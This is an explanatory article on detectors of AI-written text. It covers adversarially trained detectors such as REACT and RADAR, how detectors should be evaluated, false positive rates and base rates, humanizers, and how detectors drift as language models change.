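The rewriter gets more effective only because it receives better examples as the pool grows and the surrogate becomes more like the detector. Duan and colleagues train the detector for three passes on ordinary texts and then three adversarial passes, so that it learns the basic task before it trains on the rewrites.

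REACT tested whether the retrieved examples help by having three students rate how human 100 texts of each kind seemed, from 1 to 5. The guided rewrites averaged 3.56, close to the 3.73 for real human writing, while rewrites made without any guidance averaged 2.79. The raters did not check whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals. Like RADAR's rewriter, REACT's can drift from the original content. In one published example, it turned a one-sentence description of a video game into a chatty paragraph by someone who keeps going back to play it.

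### REACT's two loss terms

The first part of the detector's loss measures classification errors:

classification loss = −log P(correct label | original) − 0.5 × log P(AI | rewrite)

Every rewrite is labeled "AI", even if a person wrote the original. With 16 human and 16 AI texts, one adversarial pass adds 32 rewrites, so there are three AI texts for each human one. Giving the rewrites half weight reduces the imbalance to two to one. RADAR's weights balance the human and AI sides exactly.

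The other part is a contrastive loss, which controls how similar two texts look to the network. Let c be the cosine similarity between the network's embeddings of the original and its rewrite (1 minus the cosine distance that EditLens uses). Then

contrastive loss = max(0, 0.9 − c) if the original is AI text; max(0, c − 0.3) if it is human text

and the total is the classification loss plus 1.2 times the contrastive loss.

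Suppose c is 0.7. If the original is AI text, the contrastive loss is 0.2, and training moves the pair closer together until c reaches 0.9. If the original is human text, the loss is 0.4, and training moves the pair apart until c falls to 0.3. This trains the detector to keep an AI text in the same category after rewording and to distinguish a human text from a machine's version of it.

Most contrastive methods compare each text with many others, which works poorly when there are only 32 texts. REACT needs only a text and its rewrite. When Duan and colleagues removed the contrastive loss, average accuracy fell from 93.6% to 91.5% and the attack success rate rose from 10.0% to 20.8%.

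### Why REACT labels rewritten human text as AI

Duan and colleagues add the rewritten human texts as extra training data and do not count them as attacks. The language model chose the final wording, and each rewrite covers the same subject as its human original, so the pair works much like a human document and its synthetic mirror. Such pairs are valuable when there are so few texts to learn from.

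Some evidence suggests that a rewriting model leaves recognisable traces. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's answers, and no detector's AUROC fell on either of two datasets. The rewriting seems to have added the small model's patterns to ChatGPT's.

With this label, REACT, like RADAR, learns to flag a student's own essay once software has reworded it. Translation software may also cause human writing to be flagged. According to *Attacking Only Half the Data*, at a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, RADAR flagged 37% of human documents after they were machine-translated into another language and back. Duan and colleagues attacked only AI texts, so their results don't show how often REACT would make this mistake.

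A graded score avoids having to label edited text as either human or AI-generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* divides EditLens's scale into human text below 0.16, edited text from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated text above that. A developer who needs only two labels should decide before training which one a reworded human essay will get.

### What REACT gains, and when

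REACT's average F1 was 93.72, 4.95 points above GREATER, the best of the eight methods it was compared with. That average covers four datasets, four training-set sizes and three random samples of each size. Breaking the average down by training-set size shows where REACT has the advantage. Each figure in the breakdown is averaged over the four datasets.

| Training texts | REACT | GREATER | RADAR | Ordinary RoBERTa | Binoculars |
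|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91.2 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| 64 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 128 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| 256 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.2 |

With 32 training texts, GREATER and the ordinary classifier did worse than Binoculars, which uses the training texts only to set its threshold. With 256, REACT led GREATER by less than half a point. REACT's advantage is mostly in the smallest samples, and Duan and colleagues did not test samples larger than 256 texts.

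A result from a much larger dataset is consistent with this. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) added paraphrases and a contrastive loss when training a detector on 1.55 million texts, but their best version did not improve. They used a fixed paraphraser and a contrastive loss different from REACT's, so they did not test REACT itself.

Duan and colleagues then tried four attacks on each detector: replacing some of the words, paraphrasing with DIPPER, translating into German and back, and rewriting with DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model than REACT's rewriter. The attacks succeeded against REACT 10.04% of the time on average, and 3.66 percentage points more often against the best competing detector in each setting.

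The DeepSeek rewrites were especially damaging to the older adversarially trained detectors, RADAR and GREATER. With 64 training texts from RAID, RADAR classified only 60% to 70% of unaltered texts correctly. On the rewritten texts, both detectors fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, while REACT's accuracy fell much less. Neither RADAR nor GREATER was built for such small samples, so this result is stronger evidence of the risks of adversarial training with little data than of flaws in either design.

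REACT was also less secure on RAID than on average. Attacks succeeded there 22.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% on the easiest dataset. Training on poor rewrites can evidently leave a detector more vulnerable than training on none. With 256 RAID texts, attacks fooled the ordinary classifier 28.5% of the time and REACT 20.1%, but they fooled a version of REACT whose rewriter worked without retrieved examples 61.7% of the time.

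A detector can also have a high F1 score and still produce too many false positives. When Duan and colleagues limited the false positive rate to 1%, REACT caught 80.8% of unaltered AI text on average, compared with 76.3% for GREATER. But when trained on 32 texts from RAID, REACT caught only 33%, with a standard deviation of 27 points between runs. Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, caught 70% on the same test. A developer with so little data and a strict limit on false positives would do better with a zero-shot detector, at least for text as varied as RAID's.

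REACT carried over well to one unfamiliar dataset. After training on the OUTFOX essays, it averaged 87% accuracy on human and ChatGPT answers to questions, while most other detectors averaged close to 52%. RADAR scored 35.4% at every training size, with no variation between runs. Separately trained detectors would be very unlikely to get identical scores, so something probably went wrong in the RADAR part of the comparison.

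### Choosing an adversary

For a developer with a few dozen to a few hundred texts, REACT has the best results. GREATER is supported by evidence on the widest range of attacks, but it needs more data and many detector queries for each training text. Developers have full access to their own detectors, so these queries only require more computing.

Some attacks can be countered without training against an adversary. Mady and colleagues replaced lookalike letters with ordinary ones and removed invisible characters just before scoring each text. Detection rose from 11% to 97% for texts with lookalike letters and from 1% to 97% for texts with invisible characters.

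The table gives the data and hardware from the published experiments, which are not necessarily the minimum.

| System | Data | Computing cost | What the adversary needs from the detector | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 160,000 human documents, with AI text from one generator | Trains a rewriter and a detector together | A probability for every rewrite | Mainly paraphrasing |
| OUTFOX | 14,400 sets of essays to draw examples from | No training, but a large language model for every check | Labels for ten AI essays | Essays written to pass as human; paraphrasing to a lesser extent |
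| GREATER | 8,000 texts | Four A100 data-centre processors | Labels and probabilities, with repeated queries for each text | Word swaps, typing errors, mixed languages and paraphrasing; weak against its own adversary |
| REACT | 32 to 256 texts | Two RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards | One label for each rewrite | Word replacement, paraphrasing, translation and rewriting by a larger model; weaker on varied text |

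## Testing whether the training worked

All four systems did well in tests that their own developers designed. A school or publisher needs to know how well a detector works on writing that nobody selected for it, which may come from language models and rewriting tools newer than the detector.

### Keeping whole sources out of training

A random split puts every generator, domain and rewriter in both the training set and the test set, so a stricter tester leaves some sources out of training altogether. For a detector trained on ChatGPT's essays and DIPPER's paraphrases of them, the test sets could look like this:

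| AI texts in the test | New to the detector |
|---|---|
| Essays by Claude | Generator |
| Emails by ChatGPT | Domain |
| ChatGPT essays reworded by another tool | Rewriter |
| Claude emails reworded by another tool | All three |

Each test set needs human texts from the same domain as its AI texts. If the detector does badly only on emails, the developer knows to collect more kinds of writing. Related generators belong on the same side of the train-test split. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, so testing a Vicuna detector on LLaMA's text gives little idea of how it would handle an unrelated model.

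*Detecting the Machine*, a benchmark from two Indian universities, shows how much testing on a random split can overstate a detector's performance on other data. It trained detectors separately on two collections of answers to questions, one written by people and ChatGPT and the other by people and Mistral-7B, an open model. The fine-tuned networks had AUROCs of at least 0.994 on held-out answers from the collection they were trained on, but all of them did worse on the other collection. Because the two collections differ in both the generator and the kind of question, the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. The benchmark also included five more generators, and no detector did well when both the generator and the domain were new.

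Public benchmarks save developers some of this work. RAID has more than six million AI texts from 11 generators in eight domains, with 11 ways of altering them to evade detection. It compares detectors at a fixed false positive rate, but developers can train on it. Masrour and colleagues report 99.26% accuracy for Pangram 3.3 on a random sample of 66,855 RAID texts, but they warn against treating any benchmark as a current measure once it is public. Entrants to PAN submit a program, and the organisers run it on private test texts. But PAN has ranked entrants by an average of general measures such as AUROC and F1, so a high rank doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate.

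### Setting the false positive rate first

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020 in six genres, about half of them excerpts from novels, and had each of four language models write counterparts of similar length. Two University of Chicago programmes and the Google Cloud Research Program funded the work, and Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest.

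When Jabarian and Imas allowed every detector to flag up to 1% of the human texts, Pangram missed 0.05% of the texts by GPT-4.1 and GPTZero missed 0.20%. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero missed fewer than Pangram (0.25% compared with 1.31%), but it wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human texts, while Pangram flagged none.

They call this kind of limit a policy cap. Emi and Spero had already compared detectors with a 1% cap, and Jabarian and Imas tried several caps. A cap makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.5 means something different for each one. The table gives the share of AI texts missed for each of the four generators, ordered from easiest to hardest to detect.

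| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.95–2.1% | 0.10–0.35% | 0.05–0.30% |
| Originality.ai | 7.5–51% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's 100% miss rate is probably a result of how it scores texts. Its false positive rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so nearly all its scores must be close to 0 or 1. About 14 human texts scored as high as the AI texts, so the only way to keep false positives under the 0.5% cap was to flag nothing.

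The results in the strictest column are less reliable than they look. With 1,992 human texts, a single error gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap of 0.01%, and Pangram made one. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the errors. In their main results, they chose a separate threshold for each genre, which for Pangram ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A school can't set a threshold this way on the essays it is checking, because it doesn't know who wrote them. It should set the threshold on one collection of human texts and measure the errors on another.

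### Separating plain text from rewritten text

A single detection rate for all AI text depends on how much of it the tester has rewritten. In its own tests in 2025, Pangram reported the two kinds separately:

| Detector | Plain AI text caught | Humanized AI text caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% |
| Pangram before training on humanized text | 100% | 73.1% |
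| Pangram after | 100% | 93.7% |

If one text in ten had been through a humanizer, GPTZero's overall rate would have been a respectable 89%, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that it missed two-thirds of the humanized texts.

The rewritten texts also have to be usable. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI texts through a commercial humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the results in any genre, Originality.ai up to 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. But the examples they print are badly damaged. In a story about a training bill in North Dakota's legislature, the humanizer added a witness with a garbled job description, and by the end the story was about whether the federal government should mandate diversity. A detector may catch text like this because of the damage and still miss a careful rewrite.

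Some of this checking can be automated. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) used an automatic checker to compare the numbers, dates, names and quotations in each text before and after humanizing. In text from federal agencies, humanizing changed the wording of 67% to 78% of the passages in quotation marks. A tester should also have people read a sample, because the checker was validated with two AI annotators and no human ones, and because matching names and dates can't show whether an argument still makes sense.

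Wang and colleagues then tested how well detectors could distinguish the human originals from humanized texts with the same content. RADAR, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of only about 0.64 to 0.68. Jev, a general-purpose model that they simply asked to judge each text, reached 0.864, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

The strength of the rewriting matters too. In *Detecting the Machine*, light rewriting by a small model made AI text easier to detect, while heavy rewriting by the same model made it harder. A developer who tested only light rewriting would wrongly conclude that rewriting was harmless. Developers also can't assume that a rewriter built to fool one detector will affect only that detector, because researchers have found that paraphrasing guided by one detector also weakened the others they tested, including the adversarially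 trained RADAR.

### How many flags are wrong

When AI text is rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. The table shows this for 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| Essays by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 99 | 51% |

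In general, if b is the share of texts by AI, R the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

When AI text is rare, lowering the false positive rate (F) improves the share of flags that are correct far more than raising the detection rate (R). If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would give 100 correct flags, but a false positive rate of 1% would still give 99 wrong ones. Keeping detection at 95% and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would give 95 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones.

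Real values of b are uncertain. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, cites a HEPI survey in which the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text straight into assessed work had risen from 3% in 2024 to 12%. That figure is a share of students, though, and some of them may have done it in only one of many essays.

Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a student writes 40 essays and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as AI-written, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged is 33%.

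### What a clean result can prove

In July 2026, Epoch AI ran its 495 human passages through Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them but, as with the 1,000 Enron messages, the true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of getting no errors in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

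p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 495 texts the limit is about 0.6%. A detector with that error rate would wrongly flag 54 of 9,000 honest essays.

Epoch AI points out that the passages were not fully independent either, because five came from each of 99 authors. If a detector tends to be right or wrong about an author's whole style, the test is closer to one with 99 texts, and the limit rises to about 3%.

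Several other reassuring results have the same weakness. HEPI mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 student assignments. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found none in 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a blogger's test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024.

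| Human texts, none flagged | Number | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays, Pangram 3.3 | 91 | 3.2% |
| *Pan African Review* articles | 150 | 2.0% |
| Student assignments cited by HEPI | 160 | 1.9% |
| Abstracts tested by Karr and colleagues | 306 | 1.0% |
| Passages tested by Epoch AI | 495 | 0.6% |

### Pangram 4's own figures

Glickenhaus and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4. A test with no false positives would need about 73,000 human texts to support a rate that low. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram's test used a million English texts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, so the detector must have flagged about 41 of them. The review gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%. An interval calculated from 41 errors in a million is slightly wider, at 0.0029% to 0.0056%, but the sampling error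 is small either way.

A false positive rate measured on web pages, however precise, can't be assumed to hold for essays. Pangram 3.3's false positive rate on poetry was about 25 times its rate on academic writing, so a university would want the rate for its own students' writing. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* similarly criticizes a rival for publishing a rate without describing the data behind it.

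Pangram 4 missed 0.34% of 519,993 AI texts from 26 generators. Its miss rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.61% for Grok 4.3. The reported AUROC of 0.9916 is too low to be consistent with these results. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI text at a false positive rate of 0.0041% catches at least that much at every looser threshold, so its AUROC on the same texts and scores would have to be at least 0.9966. The reported AUROC presumably comes from a different, harder test.

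The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that Pangram also tested Pangram 4 on AI text from 13 humanizers and caught it 98.83% of the time. If each humanizer supplied the same amount of text, Pangram 4 caught at least about 85% of the output from the one that was hardest to detect.

### Tests by outsiders

Tests by Epoch AI, a non-profit, broadly support the vendors' claims about ordinary text. Three current models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote 297 passages from short requests. Pangram 3.3.2 caught all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages when the models imitated a particular author. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, and 16 of those 19 were fiction.

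Results for the same detector vary a lot between tests. GPTZero's false positive rate was 0% in Epoch AI's test and 0.71% in Jabarian and Imas's. Pangram, a competitor, measured it at 2.01%, while GPTZero claims 1%. Originality.ai's rate was 0.11% at a threshold of 0.5 in Jabarian and Imas's test and nearly 4% in Epoch AI's. The tests used different detector versions and different texts, and these figures alone don't show which difference mattered more.

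Results on humanized text disagree even more sharply. Karr and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, ran abstracts through a different commercial humanizer from the one Jabarian and Imas used. Pangram 3.2 then flagged only 1.5% to 3.4% of the AI versions, and GPTZero about 4%. These rates are far below Pangram's 98.83%. Possible reasons are that Pangram 4 is a newer model, that Pangram's 13 tools may not have included this one, and that academic abstracts may be an unusually difficult kind of text. The humanized abstracts were also 27% longer on average, so the tool had added material as well as reworded it.

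In May 2026, researchers at FICS, the University of Florida's cybersecurity institute, reported in *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* that a small change to the language model left commercial detectors unable to tell AI text from human text. Patrick Traynor, who leads the university's computer science department, said the tools weren't reliable enough to decide cases in which people's careers were at stake.

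### Non-native writers, then and now

The detectors of early 2023 labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI, while Pangram 3.3 labels none of them as AI. But 91 essays are too few to rule out an error rate of 3%, and developers have known about this set since 2023. Masrour and colleagues also list fewer false positives on non-native English among the changes in version 3.3, which suggests that the previous version still produced some.

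*Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on 135,389 academic documents from an editing service, each in its original form and after professional editing, and found that false positive rates on the same texts differed widely between detectors. Detectors based on simple token statistics had high rates and often rated the edited version as more AI-like. Zero-shot detectors that compare two likelihoods, as Binoculars does, had lower rates and were less affected by editing. HEPI concludes that false positives are most common in the writing of students who learned English later, and notes that vendors have published rebuttals.

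The argument has since turned to African writers. In October 2026 a journalist accused the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, of using a language model, and the winner published a response. One article had argued that detectors are biased against Africans because their schooling encourages careful, grammatical English. The blogger ran the *Pan African Review* test to answer that claim. If the style were the cause, Pangram should have flagged articles from before 2024 too, but it flagged none of the 150. The blogger also considered whether Pangram might have trained on those articles, which would make the test too easy.

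This is decent evidence against a large bias in one magazine, but it doesn't show whether any given story is by AI. Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects to treating a detector's benchmark accuracy as a verdict on a single text. The base-rate calculation gives one reason for her caution, because the chance that a flag is right depends on how many entrants used AI, which nobody knows.

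### Lightly edited text

Karr and colleagues studied how detectors score text that people write and AI polishes. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Gemini 3 Flash either polish the abstract or write a new one from the article. The table shows how many versions each detector scored at 0.5 or above, before any humanizing. Pangram gave the researchers access to its software.

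| Abstract | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–15 original, polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–25 original, polished by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written by AI, both periods | about 97% | about 85% |

Some of the recent originals may well have been written with the help of AI, so the flags on those aren't confirmed errors. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of the theology ones. This gap could mean that theologians use AI more, that their style looks more like a chatbot's, or both. Scores tended to be higher for abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary.

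The 64% flag rate on polished abstracts is a detection rate if a university bans AI editing, but a false accusation rate if it permits editing. Pangram separated the polished 2013–15 abstracts from the originals with an AUROC of 0.98, so it was very good at detecting AI editing. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 barely changed the result for the recent abstracts. Together, the flag rate and the humanizer results mean that an author who openly used AI to tidy up a draft was much more likely to be flagged than one who disguised a fully generated draft.

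Pangram addresses this with a finer set of labels. Version 3.3 labels text human if it scores up to 0.25, AI if it scores 0.75 or more, and lightly or moderately AI-assisted in between. The company says Pangram 4 labels 0.01% of polished student writing as fully AI, compared with 0.18% for its predecessor, according to eesel AI. Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini did the polishing, and their edits may have been lighter than the ones Karr and colleagues requested. "Fully AI" is also a narrower category than a score above 0.5.

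Finer labels such as "mixed" help only if institutions use them carefully. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI too raised GPTZero's false positive rate somewhat and Pangram's a lot.

### Why 96% AI doesn't mean 96% of the words

The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026) that the journal *Nature* used Pangram to check an article by Elena Vicario, the research integrity director at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario said that the ideas and the first draft were entirely her own, that AI polished the text during revision, and that people then edited it again. An older version of Pangram scored the article 100% AI, and Pangram 4 scored it 96%.

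Pangram replied that "100% AI" doesn't mean AI wrote every word. The program divides a document into segments, classifies each as AI writing, human writing or a mixture, and calculates the percentage from those classifications. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much a person contributed. If a student writes a ten-segment essay and has AI smooth the wording throughout, all ten segments may look like AI writing, and the score could be 100%. If another student writes nine segments and pastes in a chatbot's answer for the tenth, the score could be 10%, even though the argument in that segment isn't the student's own. *Nature* also found that the same passage could get a different score on its own than inside the full article.

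Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions also look at the drafting history and never treat a score as sufficient evidence of misconduct. Pangram gives similar advice, listing drafts, notes and revision records as things to check. The American Association for Cancer Research already uses Pangram's detector on peer reviews in this way. When one review received a suspicious score, the association asked the reviewer, who admitted using AI.

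## Keeping the detector current as language models and human writing change

When Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram in 2025, it made almost no errors on text from any of their four language models. OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, and Pangram classified most of the scientific abstracts written by that model as human. A detector's error rates hold only while the texts it receives resemble those in its training and test sets. They become less alike as AI companies release new models, humanizers change and people's own writing changes. Researchers call this distribution shift. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) measured how much detectors' performance drops under all three kinds of change. They propose updating a detector with the unlabelled texts it receives in use.

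### Why a published detector is a step behind

Suppose a company publishes a detector in January and the next version in April. The detector stays the same for those three months, while the makers of a humanizer can test their output against it and change their tool whenever the output is detected. Ren and colleagues describe this as a game in which the detector always moves first. Retraining doesn't end the game, because the April version also stays the same until the next release.

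Retraining is also slow because it needs reliably labeled texts, and customers' submissions are unlabeled. The company can subscribe to a publicly sold humanizer and label its output, as Masrour and colleagues did for DAMAGE, but it may not know about tools that people have built privately.

A detector that scores perfectly on its training data can still fail on text from a newer language model. If every AI-written review in that data is tidy and names no staff, the detector may have learned to rely on either feature. If it relies on tidiness, it will miss untidy reviews from the newer model.

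### A contest in three rounds

Ren and colleagues measured the disadvantage of moving first in a contest using scientific abstracts from 2020 and AI versions of them written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each round, an opponent looked for a way to rewrite the AI abstracts so that the current detector would classify them as human.

The researchers first targeted Pangram, a commercial detector. They couldn't retrain it, so they continued with two detectors of their own, both built on DistilBERT, a small language model. They retrained one on labelled AI text from all the earlier rounds. The other used test-time adaptation, training on known human abstracts and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text that included the newest rewrites.

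| Detector | Test | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Ordinary AI text | 96% | about 0% |
| Pangram | First-round rewrites | 27% | about 0% |
| Retrained on earlier rounds | Last-round rewrites | 49.2% | about 11% |
| Adapted on unlabelled text | Last-round rewrites | 99% | about 10% |

The last column is calculated from the study's balanced accuracies, which average the shares of AI and human texts labelled correctly. The retrained and adapted detectors wrongly flagged human text about equally often, so the adapted detector didn't do better by simply flagging more text. Both error rates are far too high for accusing anyone, but these detectors judged single sentences, while Pangram judged whole abstracts. The adapted detector caught 93.3% of the first-round rewrites that got past Pangram.

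Retraining made the detectors harder to defeat, though the opponent still won every round. Pangram took 10 attempts to defeat, the next detector trained on labelled text took 15, and the last took 35. This fits the finding from DAMAGE that training on some humanizers helps against others. The rewrites were also mostly usable. GPT 5.5 compared 100 abstracts with their rewrites and found that most of the content had survived, and rewrites that lost content were no more likely to pass as human.

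The opponent also defeated the adaptive detector while the detector's unlabelled batch stayed the same. The detector caught 99% only after the new rewrites had entered the batch and it had retrained. Early users of a new humanizer could therefore evade detection until the detector adapts. Ren and colleagues expect a constantly changing batch to be harder to beat, but the contest didn't include one.

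### The GPT 5.4 lapse

A detector can fall behind new language models even when nobody is trying to evade it. Thai (2026) announced the detector Pangram 3.2 in *Introducing Pangram 3.2* on 27 February, six days before GPT 5.4 came out. Ren and colleagues took 100 human abstracts from 2010 and had GPT 5.4 and several older models write a version of each, with no attempt to evade detection. Pangram 3.2 flagged nearly all of the older models' abstracts and none of the human ones, but only 34% of GPT 5.4's, even counting those it labelled "AI-assisted". With 100 abstracts, the margin of error on that 34% is about 9 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the drop.

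Pangram's own test gave nearly the opposite result. *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026), published the day after the model's release, reported that the detector flagged all ten texts GPT-5.4 wrote from in-house prompts, including a college application essay and a crochet pattern. Pangram then generated 1,141 more samples, and the detector, which had not been trained on GPT-5.4 text, labelled 1,135 of them (99.5%) fully AI-generated.

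Ren and colleagues aren't certain why the results differ. They suggest that their abstracts may have differed in length from Pangram's samples, or may have been generated in a way unlike anything in Pangram's training data. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Pangram detected older models' versions of the same abstracts. Karr and colleagues also found that version 3.2 flagged about 97% of new abstracts by Gemini 3 Flash. More likely, GPT 5.4's abstracts differed noticeably from those of its predecessors, while its essays and stories differed little. If so, both figures could be right, and a company that tests its detector on a new model using only its usual prompts can miss a failure in one kind of writing.

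In May, Pangram acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in the preceding weeks. It released version 3.3 on 13 May and reported a threefold improvement on text from GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement on text from Claude Opus 4.7, but it did not give the detection rates. When Ren and colleagues repeated their test with version 3.3.2, released on 18 May, detection of abstracts written by GPT 5.4 had recovered.

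Pangram 3.3 came out ten weeks after GPT 5.4. Noticing the problem, retraining and checking the new version presumably took most of that time. A shortage of labelled AI text can't have caused the delay, since Masrour describes generating over a thousand samples almost as soon as the company had access to the model. The experiments did not include Pangram 4.

The May announcement also suggests that humanizers had changed. Pangram says version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2. If "twice" is exact, version 3.2 caught at most half of the texts, whereas in 2025 the company reported catching at least 90% of the output from each of 20 humanizers. The two tests probably used different texts, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

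### How far detectors carry over to new models

Pangram argues that its detector usually works on new models because they inherit much of their predecessors' style. Ren and colleagues found some support for this when they trained separate DistilBERT detectors on text from different language models. Detectors trained on one Gemini model worked fairly well on other Gemini models, but detectors did much worse on models from other companies. They nearly always caught more than 89% of text from the model they had trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of gpt-oss-120b's. A detector trained on one model generally worked better on another the more alike the two models' writing was, with a correlation of 0.755.

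Zero-shot detectors are not a way out. On GPT 5.5's abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

### When human writing changes

New AI models mostly cause a detector to miss AI text, while changes in human writing cause it to mistake human text for AI text. Measuring the second effect directly would require recent texts that people certainly wrote, so Ren and colleagues imagined that chatbots had become common just after 2010. They trained a detector on AI text and human abstracts from 2010, then tested it on human abstracts from later years, all written before ChatGPT was released.

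The detector's false positive rate on human sentences almost doubled, from 14.1% for sentences from 2010 to 26.6% for those from 2020. A popular method that uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a collection is AI-written also became less accurate. Applied only to human text, it estimated that AI had written 2.3% of the sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020.

Some of this drift may come from changes in subject matter. Computer science made up a much larger share of the archive in 2020 than in 2010, and a detector trained mostly on physics and mathematics could make more errors on it even if no scientist's style had changed. A school would face the same problem if its teachers set new essay topics every year.

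Results for more recent years suggest that small detectors are already drifting. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and used them to estimate AI use in 2023 and 2025. The ordinary detectors estimated a rise between those years more than three times as large as the adapted detector did. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the adapted detector's. A large, varied training set can apparently compensate for a few years of drift.

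### Why recent human text is scarce

A developer can always generate more AI text from the latest models, but has no comparable source of recent human text. Almost anything posted online since 2022 could be partly or wholly AI-written. Screening it with the existing detector doesn't help much, because that would discard the human texts the detector mislabels as AI-written, which are the most useful ones for training it.

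Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write, and they say they heard of no other in their conversations with prominent detection companies. The buyer then has to make sure that the writers don't use a chatbot. Paid writing also differs from the emails, reviews and essays that people write for their own reasons. Because people pick up phrases from the AI text they read, even verified human writing may gradually come to resemble it.

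### How test-time adaptation works

Test-time adaptation avoids the need for labels on new AI text. The main method in the study goes as follows:

1. Collect texts that people certainly wrote, along with an unlabelled batch of recent submissions.
2. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the batch, treating the whole batch as AI for now.
3. Use the classifier's scores to estimate what share of the batch is human.
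4. Set aside that share of the batch, choosing the texts that look most human.
5. Train the classifier again on the known human texts and the rest of the batch, with the rest labelled "AI".
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 known human texts and a batch of 1,000 submissions. A new model wrote 600 of the submissions and people wrote 400, but the developer doesn't know this. After step 2, 30% of the known human texts have a human score above 0.8, and so do 12% of the batch. If no AI text scores that high, then that 12% consists entirely of human texts, and it should be 30% of all the human texts in the batch. So

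human share of the batch = 12% / 30% = 40%

and the estimated AI share is 60%. The developer sets aside the 400 most human-looking submissions and labels the other 600 "AI". At first there will be mistakes. Perhaps 60 of the 600 are really human and 540 are AI. But the 540 have a lot in common with one another, while the 60 resemble the 1,000 texts labelled "human". The retrained classifier will tend to give those 60 higher human scores, so more of them end up among the texts set aside in the next round.

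Ren and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this works. Consider only classifiers that label all known human text as human, and choose the one that labels the smallest share of the batch as human. If the human texts in the batch are of the same kind as the known ones, the classifier must label all of those as human too, so

share of batch labelled human = human share + AI share × fraction of AI texts that pass as human

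In the example, this is always at least 40%, and it equals 40% only when no AI text passes. The proof assumes that some available classifier can separate the two kinds of text perfectly and that the batch is large enough to represent both kinds.

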